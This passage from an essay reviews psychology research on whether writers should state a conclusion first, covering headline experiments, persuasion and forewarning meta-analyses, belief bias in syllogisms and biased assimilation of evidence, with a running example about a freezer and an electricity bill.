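| Headline | Memory score (out of 3) | Comprehension score (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
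| Accurate: "London air pollution cancels positive health effects of exercise in those over 60" | Highest | Highest |
| Exaggerated: "Pollution wipes out benefits of exercise, study suggests" | 0.19 lower | 0.17 lower |
| Question: "Does air pollution negate the health benefits of a long walk?" | 0.26 lower | 0.13 lower (not statistically significant) |

Scores in the experiment had a standard deviation of about 1, so even the largest of these differences is only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Exaggeration appeared to do more harm in the first experiment, where people who read the wine article after an exaggerated headline scored no better on memory than people who saw only that headline. In the second experiment, reading the article improved memory whatever the headline.

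The comparison between accurate and question headlines slightly favors stating the conclusion, but the accurate headlines also revealed some of the answers. One true-or-false item asked whether street pollution cancels out the value of exercise for most people. The accurate headline had already limited the finding to people over 60, so its readers saw the key fact twice. The question headline, like the curiosity headlines in the click experiments, also introduced no concept that would help readers follow the article.

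Carcioppolo and colleagues also asked people how much they felt at risk, and found no reliable effect of the headline in either experiment. This is weak evidence that headlines affect memory but not belief, because at least one item was a poor measure of whether people believed the article. It asked whether they were at risk of skin cancer because they drank a lot of white wine. Someone who never drinks wine would disagree even if they were certain that it causes cancer.

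In the second experiment, people also listed their thoughts about what they had read. The type of headline did not change how many thoughts they listed. The researchers suggest that future studies examine whether these thoughts agree with the message or argue against it, which a count doesn't measure.

### Memos with the main point first

Many organizations tell their staff to begin with the conclusion. Under U.S. Army guidance, for example, leaders should require the "bottom line" in the first or second paragraph. Business communication researchers have tested this practice as part of "high-impact" writing, which they compare with a bureaucratic style that leaves the purpose until the middle or end.

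*Introducing Professional Writing Skills to Future Naval Officers* (Booher and Waisanen, 2008) reviews two of these experiments. Suchan and Colucci (1989) found that people read high-impact documents faster than bureaucratic ones, understood them better and had less need to reread them. Rogers and Brown (1993) found that Army officers complied more often with written instructions to pick up additional materials when the instructions were in the high-impact style.

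These experiments measured outcomes that matter at work, but they can't isolate the effect of putting the main point first. High-impact documents also have short paragraphs, headings, lists, active verbs and personal pronouns. They follow the main point with a "contract sentence", which lists the document's topics in order. Like a concept-first opening, this sentence gives readers a framework without stating a conclusion. Because the main point and the contract sentence appear together, their effects can't be separated.

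*Investigative Report Writing* (Suchan, 1989) reviews research in which dividing sentences into indented parts, as in a list, was enough to make people read 18% faster. Other studies it reviews found that previews and topic sentences increased reading speed and improved recall. Suchan also notes that Fielden and Dulek, two prominent advocates of putting the main point first, had done no empirical research of their own and relied on internal IBM studies and senior executives' experiences.

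Easier reading does not necessarily lead to better judgment. Suchan (1998), in *The Effect of High-Impact Writing on Decision Making*, gave employees of a federal agency reports in either the high-impact style or the agency's usual bureaucratic style. Those who read the high-impact reports did not make significantly better decisions. They found the reports abnormal, which distracted them from the content. Forum members used to essays that build up to their conclusions might react similarly to a claim-first post. However, the study covered only one agency, and the reports differed in much more than their order.

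### From understanding to belief

Readers who misunderstand an argument can't judge its strength, so comprehension matters for updating. If the housemate thinks the three units on the meter were for a whole week, they will probably underestimate how much electricity the freezer uses. But someone who understands the readings perfectly may still doubt the conclusion, and could be right to, because two nights are not many and something else might have been running on Monday. This person would get full marks on a comprehension test, but the score wouldn't show whether they had changed their mind.

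Forgetting the evidence doesn't prove that someone updated badly, either. Suppose the housemate considers the readings carefully and goes from 30% to 60% confident that the freezer is to blame. By the weekend they have forgotten the readings but are still 60% confident. They responded to the evidence when they had it, and forgetting the details gives them no reason to go back to 30%.

Forgetting the reasons for a claim becomes a problem when new information arrives. If it turns out that someone ran the tumble dryer on Monday night, a housemate who remembers the readings can see that the dryer may explain much of the difference. One who remembers only that the freezer is pushing up the bill may not realize that the dryer is relevant. Britt and Larson's finding that people recall claims better than reasons suggests this could be common. Researchers could test it by telling readers, a few weeks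 after they read an argument, that part of the evidence was wrong, and then measuring whether their confidence falls as much as it should.

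## Persuasion experiments on stating and announcing conclusions

Most of the experiments so far measured what people clicked on, understood or remembered. Persuasion researchers measure how far people agree with a message after reading it. They have found that messages persuade slightly better when they state their conclusion than when they leave it out, but that people tend to resist a message if they learn beforehand what it will argue. A title such as "Legible AI problems are not the bottleneck" both states a conclusion and announces it in advance, so it isn't obvious which finding applies.

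### Stating the conclusion or leaving it out

*Standpoint explicitness and persuasive effect* (O'Keefe, 1997) lists several reasons why writers might do well to leave a conclusion unstated. Every claim an advocate makes explicit gives the audience one more thing to object to. A stated conclusion might insult readers by telling them the obvious, or seem pushy and provoke reactance, in which people who feel that someone is limiting their freedom try to restore it, sometimes by doing the opposite of what they were asked. Readers might also find a conclusion more convincing if they draw it themselves.

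On average, experiments don't support these worries. *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarizes O'Keefe's meta-analysis of 17 studies that compared messages with and without a statement of the overall conclusion. One study compared public service announcements about AIDS that explicitly recommended condoms with ones that didn't. Across the studies, messages that stated the conclusion were more persuasive, with an r of about 0.10.

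This effect is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the stated conclusion will be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if stating it made no difference.

In another 18 studies, messages that stated a specific conclusion were more persuasive than messages that stated a general one, again with an r of about 0.10. For instance, one study compared general advice on dental care with more detailed recommendations. The conclusions in these studies mostly recommended an action, so we can't be sure that a precise factual claim has the same advantage over a vague one.

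O'Keefe reports that textbooks commonly suggested that intelligent readers, and readers who already lean towards the conclusion, don't need to see it stated and might even be put off by it. The textbooks usually cited only two or three studies. The meta-analysis found no sign that the advantage of stating the conclusion depended on the audience's education or initial opinion. But with 17 studies, it could easily have missed a modest exception, and individual experiments have disagreed. One from 1957 found that a stated conclusion helped only with people who were already favorable, while one from 1965 reported that it helped only with people who were opposed.

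Comprehension is one likely reason for the advantage. In *Factors Affecting the Suasory Force of Implicit and Explicit Conclusions*, Cruz (1991) gave 176 students two editorials, one for legalizing marijuana and one for replacing their university's quarters with semesters. Each editorial had three versions. The explicit version made three arguments and stated the conclusion after each. The second made the same arguments without stating the conclusion, and the third also left out direct mentions of the topic.

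Students who read more explicit versions better understood what the writer was arguing for. Those who understood it saw the writer as taking a stronger position, and on marijuana, those who saw a stronger position moved slightly further towards it. For marijuana, Cruz estimated the strength of these links as 0.55 from explicitness to comprehension, 0.66 from comprehension to perceived position, and 0.14 from perceived position to attitude change. Multiplying them gives about 0.05, so a large gain in comprehension produced only a tiny change in attitude.

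For the semester editorial, the last link was close to zero. About a third of the students gave the writer's position the highest possible score, which left Cruz little variation to relate to their opinions. The editorial opened with the writer's belief that "a change in the current system is warranted", so some students may have guessed the rest.

Better comprehension should help people update. But the meta-analyses measured only agreement, so they can't show whether a stated conclusion helps strong arguments more than worthless ones.

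### When readers draw the conclusion themselves

Leaving out the conclusion has worked better in some experiments. Sawyer and Howard (1991) found that advertisements without a stated conclusion were more persuasive for involved audiences (people to whom the subject mattered). For uninvolved audiences, omitting the conclusion made no reliable difference. People who care about a subject may work out the conclusion themselves, and may then trust it more because it feels like their own.

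An earlier experiment by Kardes, which Cruz reanalyzed, gives only weak evidence that stating the conclusion helps less involved readers more than involved ones. It used an advertisement for a compact disc player, and some versions told readers that they would probably own one sooner than they thought, to make them feel involved. Among less involved readers, the average rating was 5.21 with a stated conclusion and 4.88 without one. Among more involved readers, it was 5.54 with the conclusion and 5.65 without. A standard test found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in the effect of stating the conclusion. The clearer result was that involved readers gave higher ratings with or without a stated conclusion.

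Advertisements are also a poor guide to research writing. *Variations of standpoint explicitness in advertising* (2010) describes two explanations Cruz later gave for why stating the conclusion seems not to matter in advertisements: they are short, and everyone already knows the conclusion is to buy the product. Most readers couldn't guess the conclusion of Wei Dai's post so easily, though people who knew his other writing might have. Cruz suggests that a message without a stated conclusion might do well when the audience is well informed or already knows the speaker's position.

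A larger experiment suggests that the effect of stating conclusions depends on whether readers have already made up their minds. *Impact of Behavioral Intention on Effectiveness of Message Features* (Buller, Borland and Burgoon, 1998) analyzed data from 768 parents of young children in Arizona. Between March and August, the researchers mailed them newsletters and brochures with arguments for protecting the family from the sun. One version listed facts without saying what readers should think or do. The other stated conclusions, and a sample of it opens with the claim that Arizonans spend too much time outdoors in the sun. This makes it similar to a claim-first text, although the researchers compared it with a version that never drew a conclusion.

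Before the mailings, the researchers had asked parents whether they planned to protect themselves and their children more that summer. The table shows how much parents' plans for protecting themselves the following winter had increased by the autumn:

| Parents' intentions beforehand | Facts only | Conclusion stated |
|---|---|---|
| No plan to increase protection | 4.74 | 3.51 |
| Planned more for themselves or their children, but not both | 2.25 | 5.74 |
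| Planned more for both | 6.77 | 6.44 |

The researchers also measured parents' plans for their children and what both parents and children had done over the summer. Within each group of parents, the same version did better on every measure. Parents with no plans to change responded better to the facts alone, as reactance theory predicts. Parents who were partway to changing responded better to a stated conclusion, perhaps because it focused them on acting. For parents already committed, the choice of version made little difference to their own plans.

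Among parents with no plans to change, the least successful messages combined a stated conclusion with intense language, such as calling skin cancer a "grotesque" growth.

The group with no plans to change had only 73 parents, and the disadvantage of stating the conclusion had disappeared when the researchers asked in February what parents had actually done that winter. All the parents had also received refrigerator magnets and brochures listing the recommended precautions, so even those whose arguments gave only facts knew what the senders wanted them to do. The experiment therefore tested how forcefully the arguments urged parents to take the precautions, more than whether readers could work out the conclusion.

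### Announcing the conclusion beforehand

Forewarning means telling people before a message what it will argue, or that it aims to persuade them. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments in which people received a warning up to 15 minutes before a message that contradicted their views. The main analysis compared them with people who received the same message without a warning.

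Across 17 comparisons, people who received a warning were less persuaded than people who did not (d = −0.38, 95% CI −0.48 to −0.28). The warned group was less persuaded in 16 of the 17. A randomly chosen person without a warning would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person with one about 61% of the time.

Warnings that gave only the topic and the position, as a claim title does, had about the same average effect (−0.42 in seven studies) as warnings that mentioned only the intent to persuade (−0.45 in five studies). The effect was weaker for written messages (−0.29) than for audio or video (−0.59), so the overall average may overstate the effect for an article.

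Wood and Quinn's explanation is that a warning leads people to counterargue, which means producing objections to a message before or while they receive it. If you tell a housemate, "I'm going to convince you that we should get rid of your freezer," then before hearing about the meter readings, they may already be thinking that the freezer is useful and that the heating was probably on that night. You then have to overcome objections that they might not otherwise have thought of.

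Experiments that made it easier or harder for people to think after the warning support this explanation:

| Situation | Effect of the warning (d) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Topic highly involving | −0.92 | 6 |
| Topic less involving | −0.01 | 6 |
| People listed their thoughts between the warning and the message | −0.64 | 3 |
| People did a distracting task between the warning and the message | 0.20, not reliably different from zero | 3 |

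When a distracting task kept people from preparing a defense, the warning had no reliable effect. If people resisted only because they disliked attempts to influence them, distraction should have mattered less. Resistance tended to be stronger when researchers asked people to write down their thoughts, although the difference from the overall average was not quite statistically significant.

The first two rows come from the same six experiments, which compared topics that mattered a lot to participants with topics that mattered less. In four of the experiments, students learned about a new university policy, such as compulsory exams for final-year students, that would begin either soon or years later. Students who might have to take the exams had a reason to look for flaws in the argument, and the warning let them start sooner.

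The figure of −0.92 is uncertain because the results for involving topics ranged from −0.17 to −2.70. The two most extreme results came from experiments with only 10 or 20 people in each group. Among studies that did not vary involvement themselves, the difference between more and less involving topics was small and not statistically significant. Involvement probably strengthens resistance, but we can't say by how much.

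Time to prepare helps people resist a message only if they are motivated to use it. A delay between the warning and the message did not reliably increase resistance in general. But in three experiments on topics that mattered to the participants, such as limits on teenage driving when the participants were high school students, people resisted more after a delay of two to ten minutes than after none (d = −0.34). Someone who clicks on a title usually sees the first paragraph within seconds, while someone who notices a title that threatens their work and opens the piece that evening has much longer to prepare.

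### Less persuasion, but rarely a backfire

People who received a warning were less persuaded than those who didn't, but they may still have moved towards the message. Wood and Quinn checked this in seven studies that included people who received neither a warning nor a message. People who received both agreed with the message more than people who received neither (d = 0.21, 95% interval 0.06 to 0.37). So warnings seem to weaken persuasion without usually reversing it.

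That result is less secure than the main one because it comes from a statistical model whose results apply only to the studies in the sample. Under a model that also allows for differences between those studies and future ones, the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.61, which includes no effect and a small backfire. Two experiments were also clear exceptions. In both, people who had listed their thoughts after the warning ended up further from the message's position than people who had never seen the message.

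Wood and Quinn also examined people's opinions after the warning but before the message. In 20 studies, people had already moved towards the position they were about to hear (d = 0.37), especially when they expected the speaker to be an expert. They moved back if the researchers said the message had been canceled. Wood and Quinn suggest people agree in advance so that they won't feel gullible if the message later persuades them. In three studies on personally involving topics, people moved away from the position instead (d = −0.31).

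Two of the experiments also included people who learned that a message existed but didn't expect to receive it, which makes them a better match for someone who scrolls past a title. Their opinions did not change significantly, even in one experiment where researchers described the speaker as an expert and the message as highly persuasive. This is reassuring for writers who fear that a claim title will turn non-readers against them, but the evidence is only two experiments from the 1970s. Someone who sees the same title every day for a week may react differently.

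### Whether resistance is a mistake

A reader who resists an argument may still be updating well. Suppose someone starts at 50% and reads an argument that seems to have a likelihood ratio of 4:1, which would take them to 80%. Because the title warned them, they look for problems and notice that the author left out a relevant study. If accounting for that study cuts the likelihood ratio to 2:1, they should end at about 67%. An experiment would record them as less persuaded than a reader who missed the problem, even though they judged the argument more accurately. But if the study makes no difference and they seized on it only because they disliked the conclusion, they should have gone to 80%.

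*Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* reports that good arguments generally persuade more than poor ones, and that this advantage grows when people think harder about a message. Involvement is one thing that makes them think harder. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), for example, people read a message from a likable or unlikable communicator who gave either two or six arguments. Those who expected a later discussion of the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's likability made no difference to them.

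Involved readers pay more attention to the reasons, but they also react most strongly to a warning. A warning makes them more accurate, rather than only more stubborn, if it lowers agreement with weak arguments more than with strong ones. Wood and Quinn recorded the strength of the arguments in each study and found no significant link between strength and the effect of the warning, which counts slightly against the idea that warnings make people more discerning. But with so few studies, they could easily have missed a difference, and comparing separate studies is a weaker test than giving strong and weak arguments to people in the same experiment. People may also judge an argument partly by whether its conclusion seems believable (belief bias).

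### Why the two findings are compatible

The findings seem to conflict only if we assume that both are about claim-first writing. As Cruz points out, earlier researchers put the explicit conclusion at the end of the message and created the other version by deleting it. The resulting experiments show whether to state a conclusion, and have little to say about when:

| What researchers compare | One group gets | The other group gets |
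|---|---|---|
| Stating and omitting | The arguments, then the conclusion | The arguments alone |
| Forewarning and no forewarning | A warning, then the message | The same message without a warning |
| Claim-first and evidence-first | The conclusion, then the arguments | The arguments, then the conclusion |

Stating a conclusion can therefore help readers understand what an argument is for, but announcing it early gives opponents time to prepare against it. An evidence-first text might still help readers understand the argument without giving opponents that time, because it states the conclusion after the reasons. Both sets of experiments are consistent with this idea, but neither tested it.

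Forewarning experiments bear more directly on timing, because everyone gets the same message. But a title, unlike the warnings in these experiments, is part of the piece, and people who click on it have chosen to read on, whereas participants in an experiment had little choice. Wood and Quinn's main analysis also included only messages that people disagreed with. Many readers of a research article have no prior opinion about its conclusion to defend, so announcing it may provoke little resistance and could help them follow the argument.

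The readers most likely to resist Wei Dai's post would be those who work on legible safety problems, because its conclusion implies that their work may do harm. They have a strong interest in the subject, a position to defend, and enough knowledge to produce objections quickly. They are also the people whose decisions the post might change. The forewarning experiments give Wei Dai some reason to keep the conclusion out of the title, but the experiments don't show that a concept title would work better.

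The closest match for a concept title is a warning that mentions only the topic. Wood and Quinn found just one study that gave people such a warning and measured their opinions after the message, so they could not analyze this type separately. They found three studies that measured opinions after a topic-only warning but before the message, and the warning had little effect (d = 0.11, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.46). Readers who don't know which side a message will take can't easily prepare against it. But these studies did not test whether people would resist the message itself. A topic-only warning also lacks the new idea that a good concept title supplies.

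### Tests that change when readers learn the conclusion

Few experiments have varied when people learn the conclusion. The closest is a 1970 experiment by Linder and Worchel, which Cruz discusses. One group learned the conclusion at the start. The other group tried to work it out from the message before the researchers told them what it was. The message persuaded the second group more.

This apparent advantage of holding back the conclusion may not come from timing alone, because the two groups also differed in effort. Linder and Worchel had designed the experiment with effort in mind. They drew on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their actions and beliefs conflict. On this theory, someone who works hard to understand an argument they disagree with feels this discomfort and can reduce it by moving towards the argument. Linder and Worchel did not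 expect the same effect in people who already agreed.

If the effort of working out the conclusion explains the result, readers changed their minds for a bad reason, because that effort has nothing to do with how likely the conclusion is to be true. People might become just as attached to the conclusion of a worthless argument after puzzling it out. Alternatively, people who work through the reasons first may understand them better, which would justify some of the extra persuasion. An experiment with only one argument can't separate these explanations.

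Readers outside an experiment may not try to work out an unstated conclusion, and those who try may fail. In Cruz's experiment, students often misunderstood messages that left out the conclusion, even though the messages were only a few paragraphs long.

Putting the claim first improved reading speed and recall for Britt and Larson's readers, not agreement. The two results are compatible because an order can make an argument easier to process without making it more persuasive. Neither set of researchers tested an order that introduces a concept before the argument, so their results don't show whether it is better to start with the claim or the concept.

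### How much any of these choices matters

Even a good experiment on where to put the conclusion would probably find a small effect. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed meta-analyses of 30 choices, such as whether to tell a story or use humor, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The typical difference in persuasiveness between the better and worse options was about r = 0.10.

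They also asked how consistent each difference was. A confidence interval shows where the average effect probably lies, but a writer wants to know what will happen with one particular message. For that, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated 95% prediction intervals, which give the range of effects to expect in a new study similar to the earlier ones. These are the results for the choices most relevant to research writing:

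| Choice | Average advantage of the first option (r) | Range to expect in a new study |
|---|---|---|
| Stated or omitted conclusion | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.37 |
| Specific or general recommendation | 0.10 | −0.16 to 0.35 |
| Strong or weak arguments | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More or less evidence | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

Stating the conclusion is better on average, but the range of effects extends well below zero. A rough calculation from that range suggests that omitting the conclusion would work better in a fifth to a quarter of new settings. Results were similarly inconsistent for most of the other choices, and for 28 of the 30, the range included effects in both directions.

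Tailoring the advice, for instance by recommending one order for experts and another for the public, does not seem to make it much more reliable. O'Keefe and Hoeken checked whether effects became larger or more consistent under particular conditions, such as with one type of audience or content. Only 15 of the choices had enough studies for this check. Even under the most favorable condition for each choice, the typical average effect was only about 0.13, and 13 of the 15 ranges still included effects in both directions.

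A small difference between two versions doesn't mean that either is ineffective, since both may persuade readers well. The review also did not cover forewarning, which has an average effect of −0.38, equivalent in size to an r of about 0.19. That is larger than most of the effects O'Keefe and Hoeken found, so announcing a conclusion to opponents could matter more than most choices of wording.

The last row of the table may be the most useful for a writer with limited time. Adding evidence had more than twice the average effect of stating the conclusion, and it was one of only two choices whose range stayed above zero. The other was disrupt-then-reframe, which had the largest average effect of all 30 (0.29). The persuader words a request confusingly, then immediately gives a simple reason to agree. This technique is more dependable than using strong arguments, but a reader who agrees because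 of it has learned nothing about whether the conclusion is true.

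## How prior belief in a conclusion changes the judging of its evidence

People tend to give more weight to evidence for conclusions they already accept. This may be a reason to hold the conclusion back, since readers can't judge evidence by whether they like a conclusion they don't yet know. Psychologists have tested this idea with logic puzzles and research reports, including some reports with the results removed.

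### Two arguments about police dogs

To measure belief bias, in which people judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, used short arguments such as these:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | No highly trained dogs are vicious. | No police dogs are vicious. |
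| Second premise | Some police dogs are vicious. | Some highly trained dogs are vicious. |
| Conclusion | Some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. | Some police dogs are not highly trained. |

The two arguments share the same invalid form, which means that their premises could be true and their conclusions false. In the first, every highly trained dog could be a police dog, as long as none of the vicious police dogs are highly trained. In the second, every police dog could be highly trained, as long as the vicious highly trained dogs are not police dogs.

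Across three experiments, 120 students accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. Belief had a smaller effect on valid arguments. Students accepted nearly 90% of those with believable conclusions and a little over half of those with unbelievable ones. The bias persisted in the third experiment, where the instructions stressed answering "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically from the passage.

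One of several explanations Evans and colleagues considered is selective scrutiny, in which people accept a conclusion if they find it believable and check the logic only if they don't. If that is right, stating the claim first could lead readers who already agree with it to skip the reasoning.

Other explanations assume that people begin with the premises. In the misinterpreted necessity account, people check the logic but don't realize that a conclusion is invalid if the premises allow it without guaranteeing it. When the premises neither prove nor rule out a conclusion, they judge it by what they already believe. In the mental-model account, people picture a situation that fits the premises and check whether the conclusion holds in it. If it does and they find the conclusion believable, they accept it without looking further. If they find it unbelievable, they look for another situation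 that fits the premises but in which the conclusion is false. In both accounts, belief could affect readers even if they read the conclusion last.

A more recent explanation is that believing a conclusion makes people more willing to call the argument for it valid, whether or not it is, without making them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, combined 22 studies with 993 participants and found that the believability of a conclusion did not generally change people's ability to tell the two apart, though its influence depended partly on their reasoning ability. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) defend a similar view in *Belief bias is response bias*. Such a bias would be less harmful than selective scrutiny, because readers would be too easy on arguments they agree with and too hard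 on the rest, but would still prefer the better arguments within each group.

Evans and colleagues also asked 48 students to think aloud. On valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, those who mentioned only the conclusion answered according to belief 70% of the time, compared with 48% for those who mentioned the conclusion and then a premise, and 30% for those who mentioned a premise first. These results seem to favor putting the evidence first, although the students chose their own approach, and good reasoners may be more likely to start with the premises.

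### Moving the conclusion to the front

In *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task*, Lambell, Evans and Handley (1999) randomly assigned 80 undergraduates to see the conclusion either before or after the premises. Each student judged eight arguments. Half the students saw each argument all at once, while the rest saw the second part three seconds after the first. The researchers expected that putting the conclusion first would strengthen belief bias and weaken logical reasoning.

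| Share of conclusions accepted | Conclusion first | Premises first |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | 61% | 83% |
| Unbelievable | 36% | 52% |
| Valid | 54% | 79% |
| Invalid | 43% | 56% |

The first prediction failed. Believable conclusions had an advantage of 25 percentage points when stated first and 31 points when stated last, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The second prediction held. Students who saw the premises first accepted valid conclusions 23 points more often than invalid ones. For those who saw the conclusion first, the gap was 11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Students reasoned less well overall when they saw the conclusion first, and the three-second delay made no reliable difference.

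The loss of accuracy was modest. Across valid and invalid arguments, about 56% of answers were correct with the conclusion first and 62% with the premises first, where guessing would give 50%. Students who saw the conclusion first were better at rejecting invalid arguments, but they did worse overall because they also rejected many valid ones. Readers who see the claim first may therefore be harder to convince in general, even of claims the evidence supports.

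These students were also slower, taking 19.4 seconds per argument compared with 15.6. Lambell and colleagues suggest that people naturally reason from premises to conclusion, and that seeing the conclusion first complicates the task because they try to fit it into their picture of the premises. Britt and Larson's readers, by contrast, read claim-first arguments faster. But they only had to understand and remember each argument, while Lambell's students had to decide whether the reasons proved the claim, so the best order may depend on the task.

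Of the experiments discussed so far, this one comes closest to comparing how well people judge claim-first and evidence-first arguments. But it is a single small study, and its key result was significant only on a one-tailed test (p < 0.034), which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The premises were two sentences long, introduced no new concept and stayed on the screen, and students had to assume the premises were true. Readers of research more often doubt the premises, or accept them and wonder how much they prove.

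Leaving the conclusion out might reduce belief bias more than moving it would. Morley, Evans and Handley (2004), in *Belief bias and figural bias in syllogistic reasoning*, found the bias when people evaluated a conclusion they were given, but not when they produced their own. However, Lambell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which beliefs influenced the conclusions people produced, so it's unclear whether leaving the conclusion out protects readers from the bias.

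### Evidence on questions people care about

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) used the death penalty, a subject many people have strong feelings about. Their participants were 48 Stanford students, half supporters and half opponents. Each read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. The research method paired with each finding varied between students, so a general preference for one method can't explain the experiment's results.

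The students then rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated the experiment, give the averages:

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study finding a deterrent effect | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Study finding no deterrent effect | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Each side thought the study that supported its view was better. This tendency to rate evidence as stronger when it supports what one already believes is called biased assimilation. Guess and Coppock found the same pattern in 118 people online.

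The students read each study's result on a card first, then read about its method and what critics had said about it. After seeing just the result, both groups reported moving towards it, even when they disagreed with it. For example, supporters of the death penalty reported moving 0.7 points against it after the unfavorable result. Once they had read the details and criticisms, they reported that the same study had moved them 0.7 points in favor of it. So in this experiment, people accepted an unwelcome claim to some extent until they had material to argue against it. However, each group had only 24 students, and nobody read the method before the result.

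Scientists also judge evidence more favorably when they agree with its conclusion. In a 1993 study, summarized in the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler sent 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics a questionnaire about an invented telepathy experiment, and about a third replied. The experiment was either well or badly designed, with a positive or a negative result. Both groups rated it higher when they agreed with the result. This effect was slightly larger among skeptics, but the difference was only marginally significant. *Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies* describes a similar pattern among people with a background in psychology, who rated a parapsychology abstract higher the more they believed in paranormal phenomena.

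One cause is that people examine arguments more closely when they disagree with them. In two experiments in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, people spent longer examining arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result. This resembles selective scrutiny, but the arguments were more like those in an essay.

In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a remedy known as "consider the opposite". They asked some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They asked others to consider, at each step, whether they would have given the same rating if exactly the same study had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced biased assimilation more. A writer who states the conclusion first can still use it. For example, someone who opens by blaming the freezer for the electricity bill can ask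 their housemate, "If the meter had risen by three units on both nights, would you have accepted that as a point in the freezer's favor?"

### When a surprising result deserves less trust

It is sometimes reasonable to judge evidence by whether its conclusion is plausible. If a bathroom scale reads 20 kilograms for an adult, it makes sense to conclude that the scale is broken. Someone with good reasons to think telepathy is impossible should likewise suspect a hidden flaw in an experiment that seems to detect it. Someone who believes in telepathy has less reason to suspect a flaw, so the two can reasonably disagree about the quality of the same study.

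The argument applies to belief bias in general. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues point out in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* that the usual definition assumes a contrast between logic and belief, which theories that treat reasoning as probabilistic don't need. Students doing a logic puzzle should ignore whether the conclusion is true because the instructions tell them to, but a reader estimating the probability of a research claim should use everything they know.

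A hidden flaw that would produce a positive result whether or not telepathy exists gives the evidence a likelihood ratio of 1:1. Suspecting such a flaw should therefore bring the ratio closer to 1:1, not past it, so the skeptic's belief in telepathy should rise less than a trusting reader's, but it should not fall. The skeptic also should not count the surprise twice by marking the study down because of its result and then treating the low mark as a further reason to reject the result.

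This defense also works better for a study than for an argument that people can inspect in full. Whether an argument is circular doesn't depend on whether its conclusion is true. Deans-Browne and Singmann ran three experiments in which Americans rated arguments on political topics such as abortion (*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*; described in Hedrih, 2025, *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*). Good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones used circular reasoning or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. People rated the good arguments higher, but whether they agreed with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did.

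That ratio could change with different arguments or more moderate participants because, according to the abstract, the study compared the maximum effect of belief with the maximum effect of quality.

The third experiment included arguments with evidence both for and against the claim. The left-wing and right-wing versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, and ended with opposite conclusions. People still gave higher ratings to the version whose conclusion matched their politics. This is hard to defend as reasonable suspicion, because both versions contained the same evidence.

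### People can criticize evidence and still move towards it

Lord, Ross and Lepper's second claim, which became more famous, was that mixed evidence pushes people further apart. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty reported becoming more favorable to it (by 1.5 points), and opponents reported becoming less favorable (by 1.7 points). If the claim is right, showing an argument to people who disagree with its conclusion might backfire.

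Guess and Coppock repeated the original experiment's procedure and got the same result, but they don't think it shows that the evidence backfired. Everyone in the original experiment saw the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group for measuring the effect of either study in that mixture. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against the death penalty, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence.

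The original students also estimated their own change of opinion. Guess and Coppock note that no replication has found polarization by measuring people's opinions before and after and taking the difference. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, conclude that true polarization after mixed evidence occurs but is infrequent. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested factual corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that reliably made people believe the false claim more strongly. In forewarning experiments, warnings usually weakened persuasion without reversing it.

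People can therefore call a study poor and still become somewhat more confident in its conclusion. Someone who writes a scathing comment under a claim-first post may have updated a little, and a researcher who collected only ratings of the argument would miss it. But an update in the right direction can still be much too small. A reader whose confidence should rise from 20% to 50% but rises only to 22% has ignored most of the evidence.

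### Judging the method before the result

If knowing a study's result distorts how people judge its method, they should judge the method more fairly when they haven't seen the result. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) tested this with people who had reviewed papers for a journal that promoted behaviorist psychology. Behaviorists often recommended rewarding children for schoolwork, while critics argued that rewards could destroy a child's own interest in a task.

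Mahoney sent 75 of these referees a short paper on the question and got 67 reviews back. The introduction and method were the same for everyone. Some referees saw results that suited behaviorists and some saw results that suited the critics. Others saw no results, and Mahoney told them that the editor would evaluate the missing parts later. Two more groups saw ambiguous results, with a discussion section that interpreted them in favor of one side or the other. Ratings ran from 0 to 6:

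| What the referees saw | Method | Scientific contribution | Noticed an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results they agreed with | 4.2 | 4.3 | 25% |
| Results they disagreed with | 2.4 | 2.4 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 36% |
| Mixed results, favorable discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 54% |
| Mixed results, unfavorable discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 29% |

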